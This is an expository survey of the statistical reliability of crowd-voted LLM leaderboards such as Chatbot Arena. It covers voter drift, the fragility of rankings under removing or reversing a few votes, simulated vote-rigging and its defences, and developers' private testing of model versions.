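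The evidence on how companies ran their models is weaker. A company can keep a model's weights fixed and still change its hidden instructions or its limit on answer length. Chen and colleagues looked for such changes by tracking answer length, and only 8 of the 40 models they checked met their standard for stability. Answers from Llama 3 70B, for example, grew about 6% longer each month. "Both are bad" votes rose more slowly among the stable models, by 1.16 points a month. Such changes could therefore explain some of the increase, but the stable models are too few and too different from the rest to show how much.

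The code for the battle page also changed 56 times during the period. When votes are compared only within the intervals between changes, the share still rises by 1.03 points a month, so sudden effects of a redesign cannot explain the whole trend. The share also jumped in the last week of the log, when traffic increased from about 5,800 to 7,500 battles a day, but the trend remains when that week is excluded.

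### Did the voters change?

Chen and colleagues tested whether votes became harsher only because new visitors were harsher than the enthusiasts who came first. They followed 24,508 voter identifiers that appeared over at least a month and found that, within the same identifier, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.90 points a month. In a smaller test, they compared the same identifier's votes on the same pair of models more than a month apart and found a rise of 2.30 points a month. If each identifier represents one person, a change in who visited the site cannot explain these increases.

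Newcomers also became harsher. With each passing month, a new identifier's first vote was 1.25 percentage points more likely to be "both are bad". Chen and colleagues think newcomers had higher standards because they had already used better chatbots elsewhere. But internet addresses identify people imperfectly. A regular voter with a new address would look like a newcomer, and several people in one office could share an identifier.

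The pattern fits rising expectations among visitors. The models on the site improved considerably between May 2023 and August 2024, and an average model from the end of that period would be expected to score about 78% against one from the start. Yet the overall share of "both are bad" votes barely changed, from 19.4% to 20.6%.

Any such adjustment seems to have been gradual, because seeing a strong model in one battle did not make a voter harsher in the next. The log cannot show whether voters wanted better answers or had become better at spotting flaws. It also cannot prove that better models caused the change, because model quality rose almost exactly in step with time. Chen and colleagues suggest an experiment in which people use stronger or weaker models and then rate the same saved answers.

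### Correcting for the drift

If visitors are becoming harsher towards every model, unchanged models can serve as a reference. Chen and colleagues tested this on 18 models with at least 10,000 votes each over at least four months. For each model, they estimated the monthly change in "both are bad" votes from pairs that excluded it, then subtracted that change from the model's own results.

Suppose the share of "both are bad" votes rises from 15% to 25% in a model's battles and by nine percentage points in battles between other unchanged models. The correction attributes nine of the ten points to the voters and the remaining point to the model.

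Before the correction, 17 of the 18 models appeared to be getting significantly worse, by an average of 1.40 points a month across all 18. After the correction, the average was 0.19 points a month, and only three models still appeared to be getting significantly worse. The method works even if the cause of the drift is unknown, but it requires the platform to keep some old models in circulation. Chen and colleagues add that repeating fixed prompts with saved answers would be stricter, because it would also hold the task constant.

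### What this means for repetition

Repeating the arena in 2024 would probably have put clearly separated models in the same order, but the share of answers that visitors found unacceptable would have been different.

Drift in absolute verdicts can also change scores, even when preferences stay the same. Chen and colleagues' ratings count "both are bad" as half a win for each model. Suppose the stronger model wins two-thirds of the decisive votes, and decisive votes fall from 71% to 56% of the total, roughly as they did in 2024. Its lead then shrinks from about 84 arena points to 66. It still ranks higher, but a reader might think the weaker model was catching up.

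The log ends in August 2024, and later changes to the site altered how models scored relative to each other. Since May 2025, visitors have been able to continue after a vote with a new pair of models, which both receive the winning answer as context. LMArena compared scores from the first vote in each session with scores from all votes. Including the later votes lowered the score of every Gemini model and raised the score of Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

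Part of the explanation seems to be which model wrote the earlier answers that the models had to build on. The Gemini models did better in later rounds when the previous winning answer also came from a Gemini model. About 30% of the votes in the July 2025 release come from later rounds. Repeating the ranking with the older page design could therefore produce different scores even if visitors' preferences had not changed.

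### Who votes, and how often

Very little is known about the voters. In December 2024 Zhao and colleagues noted that no study had described the incentives or behaviour of an average user. Bansal and Maini object that nobody can check the voters' backgrounds or education. Organisers could ask voters for this information, as those of the Basque arena did, though more questions might discourage people from voting.

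The logs show that the crowd became more international. English made up 77% of conversations in the data LMSYS analysed up to January 2024, but only 57% of the votes on unchanged pairs in the August 2024 log, where Chinese prompts made up 11% and Russian prompts 9%. In mid-2025, slightly more than half of the conversations were in English.

The most active 1% of identifiers cast 22% of the votes that Chen and colleagues studied, averaging about 70 votes each, while the rest averaged about two and a half. Some busy identifiers may represent many people who share an address at an office or university. Removing the top 1% hardly changed the rise in "both are bad" votes, but that does not show whether heavy voters shift the ranking towards their own tastes.

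Concentration reduces the independent information in the votes. If votes from the same identifier had a correlation of 0.5, 1.26 million votes spread evenly over 398,059 identifiers would be equivalent to about 605,000 independent votes, but with the observed concentration they would be equivalent to at most 140,000. A margin of error that treated every vote as independent would then be about a third of the correct width. A correlation of 0.5 is probably too high for votes on different prompts and models, so the real loss is likely smaller.

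### Rankings by language and task

Voters who write in different languages may rank models differently, and combining opposed preferences can produce a ranking that misrepresents many of the voters. Moondra, Lanka and colleagues (2026) argue in *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading* that this has happened. They used the July 2025 release, with 89,193 decisive votes and 19,375 ties on 52 models in 116 languages. They fitted one global ranking and 388 separate rankings for groups of votes divided by language, language family, type of task and combinations of these.

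The top five models in the global ranking shifted by an average of 5 to 14 places in the rankings for individual language families. Grok 4, one of those five, came last in the family that includes Arabic and Hausa. Dividing votes by task alone made much less difference, and the resulting rankings predicted votes about as poorly as the global one.

The paper also names time as a source of disagreement, but its evidence is weak. The gaps between models were much smaller in rankings from votes grouped by hour than in rankings from votes grouped by language. LMArena's scores change when later rounds are included, which is clearer evidence that voting conditions can matter.

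Two of the paper's arguments against the global ranking are weaker than they look. The paper reports that about 72% of decisive votes cancel out, each matched by an opposite vote on the same pair of models. But if model A wins 64 of 100 battles with model B, B's 36 wins cancel 36 of A's, so 72 votes cancel even if all the voters have the same tastes. The paper also objects that the global ranking gives the actual winner at least a 70% chance in only about a tenth of votes. A 70% chance requires a lead of 147 arena points, so even a correct ranking would rarely give one of two similar models that high a chance.

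Moondra and colleagues also describe the top 50 models as statistically indistinguishable, because only 50 points separated first from fiftieth place on the live leaderboard in May 2026. They convert this gap to a 53% win rate, but on the arena scale it corresponds to 57%. That lead is modest, but about 190 decisive votes between the two models would be enough to detect it.

Small samples weaken the case for large differences between languages. The study accepted groups with as few as 50 votes, or about two battles for each of the 52 models. A model that happens to win both can receive an extremely high score. In Moondra and colleagues' example from Italian creative writing, the fitted ranking orders four models even though the votes link them only in two separate pairs.

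Small groups therefore produce large gaps between models partly by chance. The language groups had larger gaps than random groups, but this rules out chance only if the random groups were equally small. The study also tested each group's ranking on the votes used to create it, which makes any ranking look more accurate than it would be on new votes.

Earlier data suggest that the type of prompt can change the size of a lead without reversing it. LMSYS took 30 prompts from each of several topics and asked GPT-4-Turbo to compare the answers of GPT-4 and Llama-2-70b. GPT-4 was ahead in all eight topics listed, but its win rate ranged from 97% on programming games in Python to 53% on film recommendations. The samples are small and the judge was a model, but the results show how a change in the mix of prompts could widen or narrow the gap between two unchanged models.

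### Small portfolios of rankings

Moondra and colleagues propose replacing the single global ranking with a small "portfolio" of rankings. A ranking "covers" a vote if it gave the actual winner at least a certain chance of winning, such as 65%. A portfolio covers a vote if any of its rankings does. A simple algorithm builds the portfolio by starting with the ranking that covers the most votes, then repeatedly adding the one that covers the most votes not yet covered.

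Five rankings covered more than 96% of the votes, compared with 21% for the global ranking at the same threshold. Moondra and colleagues conclude that the vast majority of users fall into one of five preference clusters.

That conclusion does not follow, because five chances to be right make high coverage easy. Take a ranking that confidently picks a winner in every match-up but has nothing to do with the voters. It will be right about half the time. The chance that at least one of five such rankings is right is

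$$1 - \left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^5 \approx 97\%$$

The global ranking covers fewer votes because it is a single ranking and its predictions are rarely confident. The five rankings chosen at the 65% threshold also do not seem to match natural groups of users. They come from Thai prompts, Dutch creative prompts, Japanese mathematics, Arabic code and Romanian prompts that need specialist knowledge, but more than half of the votes they are supposed to explain were on English prompts.

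The same method can choose a portfolio of models. At a stricter threshold, six models chosen this way covered 39% or 61% of votes, depending on the algorithm, while the top six in the global ranking covered 21%. But each vote compares only two models, so the researchers had to infer from the group rankings whether that voter would have liked the others, and the coverage figures depend on the same small samples.

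A portfolio of rankings would help users only if they knew in advance which ranking to trust. Researchers could test this by fitting a ranking for each language on some of the votes and using it to predict the rest. If the Thai ranking predicted the remaining Thai votes better than the global ranking did, Thai speakers would have good reason to use it.

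## Re-analyses that remove, change or add votes

Since 2025, several teams have removed, reversed or added votes in data released by Chatbot Arena and counted how many changes it took to alter the ranking. This is a harsher test than checking whether different groups of voters agree on a ranking. In one case, removing two of 57,477 votes changed the leader.

### Removing the most influential votes

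Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, looked for very small sets of votes whose removal would put a different model first. Trying every set is hopeless, since 57,477 votes already contain 1.65 billion pairs of votes. They instead estimated how much each vote pulls on the scores, using the Bradley–Terry fit to the full data:

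$$\text{pull of one vote on the strengths} \approx H^{-1}x\,(y-p)$$

Here $p$ is the predicted chance that the first model in the battle wins, and $y$ is 1 if it won and 0 if it lost. The vector $x$ records which two models met, and the matrix $H$ measures how much information all the votes together carry about the models' strengths. The factor $y-p$ gives surprising results more influence. If a model had a 90% chance of winning, a loss lowers its score nine times as much as a win would raise it.

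The researchers then removed the votes that did most to keep the leader ahead of a close rival, refitted the Bradley–Terry model to the rest and checked whether the order had changed. This second fit confirms every change they report. But the search can miss votes that matter only in combination, so removing even fewer votes may be enough to change the order, and a ranking that passes the test may still be fragile.

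| Data | Who judged | Removals that changed first place | Share of the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | Visitors | 2 of 57,477 | 0.003% |
| NBA basketball | Final score | 17 of 109,892 | 0.015% |
| Chatbot Arena | Language model | 9 of 49,938 | 0.018% |
| Vision Arena | Visitors | 28 of 29,845 | 0.09% |
| Webdev Arena | Visitors | 18 of 10,501 | 0.17% |
| Search Arena | Visitors | 61 of 24,469 | 0.25% |
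| MT-bench | Language model | 40 of 2,400 | 1.67% |
| Professional tennis | Match result | 6 of 278 | 2.16% |
| MT-bench | Experts | 92 of 3,355 | 2.74% |

Vision Arena, Webdev Arena and Search Arena apply the same voting method to questions about images, web design and web search. MT-bench was the only language-model ranking that kept its leader when the researchers removed 1% of the votes. It uses a fixed set of 80 multi-turn questions, and its expert judges were mostly graduate students.

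Lower places on Chatbot Arena could be just as fragile. Removing one vote changed which models were in the top ten, and removing three changed the top five, although changing the top three required removing 29 votes.

The two votes that decided first place were both losses by GPT-4-0125-preview to much weaker models, Vicuna-13b and StripedHyena-Nous-7B. Removing them moved it above another preview version of GPT-4. One visitor had asked how to package Python code, and the other had asked for ideas for C++ projects to put on a CV. Huang and colleagues had GPT-5.1 compare the answers, and it rated GPT-4's higher both times. The votes may well have been mistakes, but the method picked them because they were upsets, without taking the text of the answers into account. Removing other upsets of the same size would have had much the same effect.

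### Why a near-tie fails the test

The removal test measures how far a score can move when someone who knows every result removes the most influential votes, so it has the advantage of not assuming that votes are independent. A lead can be statistically clear and still fail the test, because a confidence interval describes only how far the score would typically move if a different random sample of visitors had voted.

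Suppose A wins 5,100 of 10,000 battles against B. That lead barely exceeds its margin of error, and removing 201 of A's wins, about 2% of the votes, puts B ahead. If A instead wins 502,000 of a million battles, the evidence that A is better is about twice as strong, yet removing about 0.4% of the votes reverses the order. The share needed to reverse the order depends on how close the contest is, and collecting more votes does not raise it.

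The top models on Chatbot Arena were so close that anyone reading their scores with confidence intervals would already have called them tied. Huang and colleagues also removed a random 1% of the votes, 100 times. The leader stayed first in 77 of these trials on Chatbot Arena and in all 100 on every other dataset. Removing 1% of the votes at random typically shifts the gap between two models' scores by about a twentieth of its margin of error. To lose first place in 23 of 100 trials, the leader must have been ahead by only about 4% of that margin. A second set of trials, which removed 0.1% of the votes and changed the leader three times, suggests a lead of about 3%.

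To meet this objection, the researchers repeated the test on ranks based on confidence intervals, in which several models can share first place. They counted a change whenever a model joined or left the top group. This took the removal of 29 votes on Chatbot Arena (0.05%), 25 on Search Arena (0.10%), 125 on Vision Arena (0.42%) and 160 on Webdev Arena (1.5%). These ranks are more robust on most platforms but still depend on few votes. However, on the first three platforms, one more model joined the tie for first. There will often be a model just outside the top group, and adding it is a much smaller change than replacing the leader.

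With all battles involving the runner-up on Chatbot Arena excluded, it took 38 vote removals, rather than two, to change the leader. With the second to fifth models all excluded, it took 63. That is still only about 0.1% of the votes, so the near-tie explains much of the fragility but not all of it.

Huang and colleagues suggest that MT-bench held up better because it used expert judges and carefully designed questions. The expert judges cannot be the whole explanation, since changing the MT-bench ranking also took more than 1% of the votes when a language model was the judge. The percentages also exaggerate the difference between the two platforms. MT-bench compared only six models, so each took part in about 1,100 battles, not far below the average of 1,800 for the 64 models on Chatbot Arena. Changing the MT-bench ranking took 46 times as many votes as changing Chatbot Arena's, but nearly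 800 times as large a share of the data. MT-bench's leader, GPT-4, had a larger lead, which difficult questions may have helped to create.

Basketball is a useful comparison because its rankings can be based on final scores instead of votes, which may be careless. In an NBA ranking of 50 teams, removing 17 of 109,892 games changed the leader. A ranking with many competitors and a close race at the top will be easy to change even if every result is correct.

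### Reversing and adding votes

*A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation* (Oyarhoseini, Lin and Karimi, 2026) extends the method from removing votes to reversing them and adding new ones. It allows changes of up to 5% of each dataset.

| Data | Removals found by Huang and colleagues | Removals found by Oyarhoseini and colleagues | Reversals | Additions |
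|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | 2 | 5 | 3 | 9 |
| Vision Arena | 28 | 50 | 25 | None found |
| Webdev Arena | 18 | 179 | 12 | None found |
| MT-bench, experts | 92 | 92 | 46 | None found |

Reversals are the most efficient because each one takes a win from one model and gives it to another. These numbers are upper limits, because Oyarhoseini and colleagues needed 179 removals on Webdev Arena although a set of 18 was enough. They also failed to change three of the leaders by adding votes, probably because their search was limited. A reversal is a removal plus an addition, and 25 reversals were enough on Vision Arena, where the researchers could have added about 1,500 votes.

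They also set a stricter standard, under which the lower model had to finish above the upper one with no overlap between their confidence intervals. This took 13 times as many changes on average. The number of removals rose from 2 to 19 at the boundary between 22nd and 23rd place on Chatbot Arena, and from 3 to 342 at the boundary between 12th and 13th on Webdev Arena. The researchers chose a different boundary for each dataset, so these results do not describe first place, but they show that swapping two models takes far fewer changes than producing convincing evidence for the wrong order.

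The ranking as a whole was much more stable than its first place. Reversing thirty votes, chosen to do as much damage as possible, lowered the agreement with Chatbot Arena's original order from 1 to about 0.985 on Kendall's tau, a measure of how many pairs two rankings put in the same order. About 15 of the 2,016 pairs among the 64 models changed order. Removing thirty votes changed about six pairs, and random changes had almost no effect. A few bad votes are therefore unlikely to mislead someone who uses the leaderboard to tell strong models from weak ones.

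Removing a whole model changed the Chatbot Arena ranking more. When Oyarhoseini and colleagues deleted the most influential model, which took part in 6.2% of the battles, 28 other models changed rank, one of them by ten places, and five of the top ten positions changed. The same step on MT-bench deleted 30% of the votes but changed no ranks. They present this as a warning about retiring models, but retiring a model from new battles is a milder step than deleting its history, provided the platform keeps the old votes. Arena publishes a list of the models it has retired from battles, so outsiders can at least see when the set of competing models has changed.

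### Why votes on other models matter

Removal tests do not require bad-faith voters, but other studies simulate them by adding dishonest votes to a stored set of real ones. None of the research teams tried to change the live rankings, and their results are not evidence that anyone has rigged them. In *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025), whose authors worked with Chatbot Arena's developers, the platform said it knew of no attempts to manipulate its leaderboard.

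A surprising result of this work is that someone can raise a model's rank by voting on battles in which it does not appear. This is possible because of the ranking's link to the Borda count. If all pairs meet equally often, the ranking follows each model's total wins, so a rival's wins against third models count as much as its wins against the promoted model.

Suppose three models, A, B and C, meet in 100 battles per pair. A and B win 50 each against one another, A beats C 60 times and B beats C 64 times, so B leads A by 114 wins to 110. If five visitors vote for C over B even though they prefer B's answer, B drops to 109 wins and A takes first place with its total still at 110.

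By the same arithmetic, adding models can change the order of those already ranked. In the earlier example where B led only because it always beat C, a second copy of C would raise B's average win rate from 70% to 80% and leave A's at 60%. A developer could therefore benefit from entries that have no chance of ranking first.

Fleisig and colleagues measured these effects on about 100,000 public votes covering 55 models. They also tested what they call strategic prompting, in which every vote is honest but the prompts come from an area where the favoured model does well. Prompts in Hungarian moved one model from 33rd place to 18th.

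| Method | Limit | Largest rise |
|---|---|---|
| Strategic votes | 10,000 votes, about 10% of the data | 20 places |
| Honest votes on favourable prompts | 10,000 votes, about 10% of the data | 15 places |
| Copies of another model | 10 copies | 15 places |
| Copies and favourable prompts together | Both limits | 45 places |

These are the largest rises for any model, and most were smaller. Copies typically lifted a model by one to seven places. The paper's summary attributes the 45-place rise to combining its attacks, but that test did not include strategic votes. Such a large rise was also exceptional, since only nine models rose more than ten places with copies and prompts together, compared with 23 under strategic voting alone.

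The effects also look larger when measured in places than in points. Fleisig and colleagues found that the models easiest to move by strategic voting scored just below a cluster of others. Among the top hundred models in November 2026, a rise of 20 places would have taken about 18 points on average.

Some of this reordering happens without manipulation. When Fleisig and colleagues removed one family of models at a time, such as all the Claude models, the remaining models moved by up to four places. Deleting the same number of battles at random reproduced only part of this movement.

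### How many votes manipulation would take

Fleisig and colleagues tested datasets from a quarter to twice the size of their own and found that the number of strategic votes needed rose roughly in proportion to the size of the dataset. They made the larger datasets by resampling the same votes, so it is uncertain how far this holds as an arena grows. If it does, strategic votes equal to 10% of those on the text leaderboard of 22 November 2026 would number about 920,000, more than the leaderboard was then receiving in two months. Even the 2% that was enough for a gain of two or three places would be about 185,000 votes. Fleisig and colleagues consider the smaller leaderboards for code and search more exposed, since these have about as many votes as the dataset they studied.

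The two vote-rigging papers of 2025 used a much larger log of about 1.7 million votes. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* found in simulations that moving a leading model by one place usually took fewer than 1,000 dishonest votes, and that lifting the fifth-ranked model to first took 3,127. Models near the bottom had fewer votes and were easier to move, and 381 dishonest votes lifted the last-ranked model four places.

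These numbers exclude the battles in which the manipulator didn't vote. In this simulation, the manipulator voted only when the chosen model seemed to be in the battle, which was rare. Casting 3,127 votes for the fifth model therefore took about 206,000 battles. The whole site handled roughly that many in a month in the summer of 2024, so such an attack would be hard to hide.

*Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (Min, Pang and colleagues, 2025) showed that a manipulator can promote a model more efficiently by also rigging votes on battles between other models. With 20,000 rigged votes, models rose about ten places on average when the manipulator used every battle, but only four when using just the battles that included the promoted model. In another test, a model in 92nd place rose five or six places without appearing in any of the rigged battles. Adding 100,000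 normal votes reduced the gain by only about one place.

The ten-place gain depends on the manipulator always knowing which models wrote the answers. When Min and colleagues hid the models' identities in half of the battles, the gain fell to between four and six places, so even imperfect anonymity limits manipulation.

### Detecting dishonest voters

Chatbot Arena's early test for anomalous voters adds up how surprising a person's votes are. Each vote receives a value $p$, which is roughly the share of earlier votes on the same pair of models that went at least as far in the same direction. The test then combines a user's first $j$ votes into one number:

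$$M_j = -2\sum_{i=1}^{j} \ln p_i$$

The less common a vote is among earlier voters, the more it adds to $M_j$. If only 10% of earlier voters chose a model, a vote for it adds about 4.6. The platform checks the total at five random moments within the first 100 votes, so that users can't time their behaviour, and flags anyone whose total is higher than chance would explain.

LMSYS reported a true positive rate of 90%, but that term usually means the share of anomalous users that a test catches, which was only 52% in the small trial described earlier. The 90% is closer to the share of flagged users who really were anomalous, 13 out of 14. A flag was therefore fairly reliable, but the absence of one was weak evidence that a user was normal. The trial also provides almost no evidence about how accurately the test detects manipulation, because LMSYS chose the anomalous users for their meaningless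 prompts, not for trying to promote a model.

Both 2025 papers tested a similar detector in simulation and found that it caught crude manipulators but missed those whose votes mostly looked ordinary. One proposed remedy is to publish slightly altered scores, so that a manipulator who imitates the public ranking stands out from real voters. Larger alterations catch more manipulators but make the public ranking less accurate.

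Min and colleagues also tried discarding votes that contradict the existing scores. Even when they threw out every win by a model with less than a 30% chance of winning, manipulators gained six or seven places, compared with about ten without the filter. The filter would also distort a ranking that nobody had manipulated. If one model beats another in 75% of battles, the filter would discard all its losses to that model and make it look unbeatable. It would also slow the correction of a score that was wrong to begin with.

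### Making manipulation harder

Because detection is unreliable, another defence is to make attacks more expensive. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* estimates that attacking an undefended arena would cost about 440 dollars. Requiring logins and limiting each account's activity would force a manipulator to obtain many accounts. Refusing to count repeated prompts would add about 2.20 dollars per prompt, or about 450,000 dollars for the 206,000 battles needed to lift the fifth model to first. The paper warns that refusing repeated prompts may not work if a model's answers are naturally easy to recognise, and that no defence can stop a rich opponent who hires many real people to vote.

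Logins and voting limits do not protect against added models or carefully chosen prompts. Fleisig and colleagues suggest preventing developers from submitting many similar models at once. To counter prompts that favour one model, they propose grouping similar prompts and giving each group equal weight, so that many questions in one language would count no more than a few. They worked out a statistical version of this idea but did not test it on votes.

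They tested a scoring rule that gives more weight to wins by highly ranked models. It is based on a variant of the Borda count in which a voter's first choice gets one point, the second half a point, the third a third of a point, and so on. A blend of three-quarters of this weighting and one-quarter ordinary weighting cut the largest gain from added copies from 15 places to 8. But the average gain rose slightly, from 2.74 places to 2.81, and with the full weighting it rose to 4.39. The blend therefore limits extreme cases but doesn't make the typical model harder to move. The new weighting also gives less weight to upsets by low-ranked models, which protects the leaders from deserved defeats as well as dishonest votes.

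Real elections provide some evidence that such a rule helps. Kiribati uses the ordinary Borda count for some elections, and Nauru uses the variant. Fleisig and colleagues cite research that found strategic voting and strategic nomination in both countries but judged them much less effective in Nauru.

To make rankings less fragile even when nobody manipulates the votes, Huang and colleagues recommend asking voters how confident they are, filtering out prompts that do not separate models, and having mediators review the votes in more detail. They also encourage leaderboard users to run the removal test before publishing results. The test takes less than three minutes for 50,000 votes on a personal computer. It would be most useful for deciding how to announce a result, since a platform can report a tie if a few votes decide first place.

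Chatbot Arena has adopted several of these defences. By January 2025 it used bot detection, limits on how fast people could vote and checks for malicious users, and it was adding logins and reCAPTCHA, Google's test for telling people from bots. It added the filter for unusual voting patterns later that year. The current rules also let Arena adjust how often a public model appears to protect "leaderboard integrity". Logins have a drawback for an arena that wants a broad crowd, because people may use the site differently once they are no longer anonymous, which could change the prompts and preferences behind the ranking.

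## Outside audits and test submissions

Outsiders who want to promote a model have to cast many dishonest votes. Developers can more easily raise their scores by testing many versions in private and releasing the one that scores highest, or by training a model on the arena's own prompts. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, argued that a few large companies had gained an unfair advantage in these ways and that the platform's policies had helped them. LMArena disputed most of the findings.

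### How the audit worked

The study draws on about two million battles and covers 243 models from 42 developers. Most of the battles came from logs the platform had released, which leave out private tests. To find the private models, the researchers scraped another 5,800 battles from the live site between January and March 2025. They prompted the anonymous models to identify their developers, and assigned a model to a company if its answers consistently named that company. This method can assign models to the wrong company. The scraping also coincided with Meta's preparations for Llama 4, so Meta's count of private models may be higher than usual.

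Many of the researchers worked at Cohere, whose model Command A competes on the leaderboard, so the company had a commercial interest in the result. The others came from universities and a nonprofit laboratory. In November 2024 the Cohere researchers asked the platform why one of their models was getting so few battles, and learned during those talks that some companies were testing several private versions at once. Cohere also had evidence that most outsiders lack, including 197,217 conversations that the arena had sent to its models.

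### Private tests before a launch

Singh and colleagues counted 27 private models from Meta on the main arena in March 2025, and another 16 on the arena for images. They also counted 10 from Google on the main arena, but found none from academic laboratories. They concluded that only some developers knew they could test several versions.

LMArena replied that its policy on unreleased models had been public since March 2024 and that any developer could submit as many versions as capacity allowed. It had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere since January 2025, including models that handle images, which it said was two to three times as many as for companies such as OpenAI and xAI. So Cohere, at least, could get private tests once it asked. But LMArena also promised to state this right in a future policy, which suggests that the existing one had not made it clear.

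The platform's first public reply defended the system by saying "we only publish the score for the model they release publicly". Willison found this disappointing because it did not address the paper's argument. A company that releases whichever version did best in private testing still has an advantage, even if only that version's score is published.

### Why the best of many scores is too high

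Suppose a developer enters several copies of the same model. Each copy fights its own battles, so luck pushes some scores up and others down. A single score is right on average, but the highest of several is not, because the copy with the best luck is the one that comes first. If each of $N$ copies has a true score of $\mu$ and its measured score has a standard error of $s$, then

$$E[\text{highest score}] = \mu + c_N\,s$$

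Here $c_N$ is the average of the highest value among $N$ draws from a standard normal distribution. It is 0.56 for two copies, 1.54 for ten and 2.00 for 27. The average excess in arena points, with closely matched opponents whose scores are already known, is as follows:

| Copies tested | 1,000 votes each | 3,000 votes each |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 | 4 |
| 10 | 17 | 10 |
| 27 | 22 | 13 |
| 50 | 25 | 14 |

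The excess grows slowly with the number of copies and shrinks as each copy gets more votes.

Statisticians call this the winner's curse, and it also affects leaderboards where nobody tests in private. Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026) measured it on static benchmarks in *SOTA or Luck?* by repeatedly resampling the questions and reranking the models. On SWE-bench Verified, which has 500 programming tasks, two of 173 models shared first place with 79.2%, and the researchers estimated that 0.9 percentage points of that score was luck. In 2025 a new record on that benchmark typically beat the old one by only 0.8 points. Private testing adds another round of selection that leaderboard readers cannot see.

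### Eleven points or fifty

LMArena estimated that a developer who tests 50 versions with 3,000 votes gains about 11 points, close to the 14 in the table. Second and third place were 11 points apart in mid-November 2026. Singh and colleagues simulated a gain of about 50 points from testing only 20 versions. A summary box in the same paper puts the gain at about 100 points from 10 versions, which does not match the main text.

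LMArena estimated the effect of luck alone, while Singh and colleagues assumed that the versions differ in true strength, so a developer who tests more of them is also more likely to find a good one. A 50-point gain from testing 20 versions requires measured scores with a standard deviation of about 27 points. With 3,000 votes per version, chance alone would produce a standard deviation of only about 6 points. Standard deviations combine by their squares, so the true strengths must still have a standard deviation of about 26 points. About 47 points of the gain would then reflect real differences in how much voters like the versions, and about 3 would be luck.

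LMArena objected that an earlier simulation drew scores from a bell curve with an arbitrary spread. The revised paper simulates battles and fits a Bradley–Terry model to them, but the size of the gain still depends on how much the model versions are assumed to differ.

LMArena also argued that any sizeable gain must come from a better model, and that a good benchmark should help developers find their best one. This is a reasonable defence of the score's accuracy, but it does not address the complaint about fairness, because a company that can choose among 27 versions has an advantage over one that enters a single version. "Better" here also means more popular with arena voters, so if voters share a bias towards long or confident answers, private testing helps a developer find the version that benefits most from it.

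More votes gradually remove the part of the gain that is due to luck. If luck gives a model an 11-point excess after 3,000 private votes, 3,000 fresh votes cut that excess to about 5.5 points, and 27,000 cut it to about 1. *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas* points out that counting only fresh votes would remove it immediately. Neither method would remove a real advantage with voters.

### The same model entered twice

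Singh and colleagues also ran a live experiment in March 2025, submitting two identical copies of Aya-Vision-8B, a small Cohere model, without disclosing that they were the same. One scored 1052 and the other 1069, each with a margin of error of about 21 points. Four other models ranked between them.

LMArena, which gives the lower score as 1054, replied that the intervals overlap and that the difference is ordinary statistical noise. The arithmetic supports this, since two identical models with margins that wide would score at least 17 points apart about a quarter of the time. The arena measured the same model twice and got scores that agreed within their margins, so the experiment is a small successful replication of the scores. The ranks agreed much less closely, because so many models had similar scores that a difference of only 17 points changed the model's rank by five places. A developer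 who published only the better result could have presented the higher rank as progress.

In a second test, the researchers entered two versions of the larger Aya-Vision-32B, both candidates for release. The versions scored 1097 and 1059, with nine models between them. Equal models would produce a gap this large only about 3% of the time, so voters probably preferred one version to the other. This somewhat supports the assumption behind the larger simulated gain, although one pair cannot show how much versions usually differ.

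*Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas* later studied the effect of submitting identical copies of a model on a larger scale. It treated the platform's leaderboard scores on 1 January 2026 as the true scores, simulated new votes, and counted a developer's best copy as its result. Some models rose seven or more places with one extra copy. The gains were larger on leaderboards with few votes per pair, such as those for coding and expert questions, and for models whose scores were close to those of many others. All the copies in the simulation were public, so banning private tests would not prevent these gains.

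The paper proposes that each developer rank its own models in advance. The platform would then cap each model's score at the lowest score among the models its developer ranked above it. If a developer enters two copies of a model and ranks the first higher, the second can't finish above the first, however lucky its score. To benefit from luck, the developer would have to guess beforehand which copy would score higher. The rule would also penalise a developer who made an honest mistake in ranking its models, so a milder version applies only where the confidence intervals overlap.

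Yang and Chen (2026), in *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, asked how many hidden versions it would take to make a published lead unconvincing. On a static benchmark, the answer depends on how similar the versions are. Versions that answer the same questions correctly get similar scores, so testing 27 of them gives a developer far fewer than 27 independent chances at a high score. On an arena, even identical copies can score differently because they get different prompts, voters and opponents.

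Yang and Chen tested this on 135,632 released battles among 52 models and found almost no correlation between the chance errors of models from the same company. Under their standard test, a lead is clear if it exceeds about 1.6 standard errors. Allowing for 27 hidden versions with the most cautious common correction raises that threshold to about 2.9. The leader was 2.5 standard errors ahead, which passes the standard test but not the corrected one. Most other gaps near the top failed even the standard test, though one of 3.9 standard errors passed both.

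They used 27 only as an example and did not claim that the leader's developer had tested that many versions. Static leaderboards did no better in the same study. On the Open LLM Leaderboard, only three of the 394 leads between adjacent models were clear, even before any correction for hidden versions.

### The Llama 4 model that was not released

The best-known dispute over a test submission involved Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, released in April 2025. The model that took second place on the arena, "Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental", was different from the one people could download.

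In a statement quoted by Willison, LMArena said Meta should have made it clearer that the experimental model was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". It added that Meta's reading of the rules did not match what the platform expected. LMArena published some of the battles and promised to add the downloadable version to the leaderboard and revise its policies.

The experimental model's score was misleading because readers took it to describe a product they could use. More votes would not have fixed this, because the problem was not due to luck. Voters may well have preferred the experimental model, and the arena could have measured their preference correctly. In Yang and Chen's fit to the later votes, the experimental model was still in the top ten, though its lead over the next model was too small to be clear.

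In an interview that Willison also quotes, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said that benchmarks like the arena are often skewed towards particular uses that differ from how ordinary people use a product. He said Meta tried to base its decisions on how people use its own assistant. That is a reasonable argument for giving arena scores less weight, but it does not justify entering a specially tuned model under the name of a different one.

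One of the computer scientists interviewed for *The Trust Paradox* (2026) mentioned the episode as a reason to distrust arenas, yet all eight participants preferred leaderboards based on human votes to static benchmarks. Eight people are too few to represent the field, but their answers suggest that people can distrust arenas and still distrust the alternatives more.

### Who gets the battles

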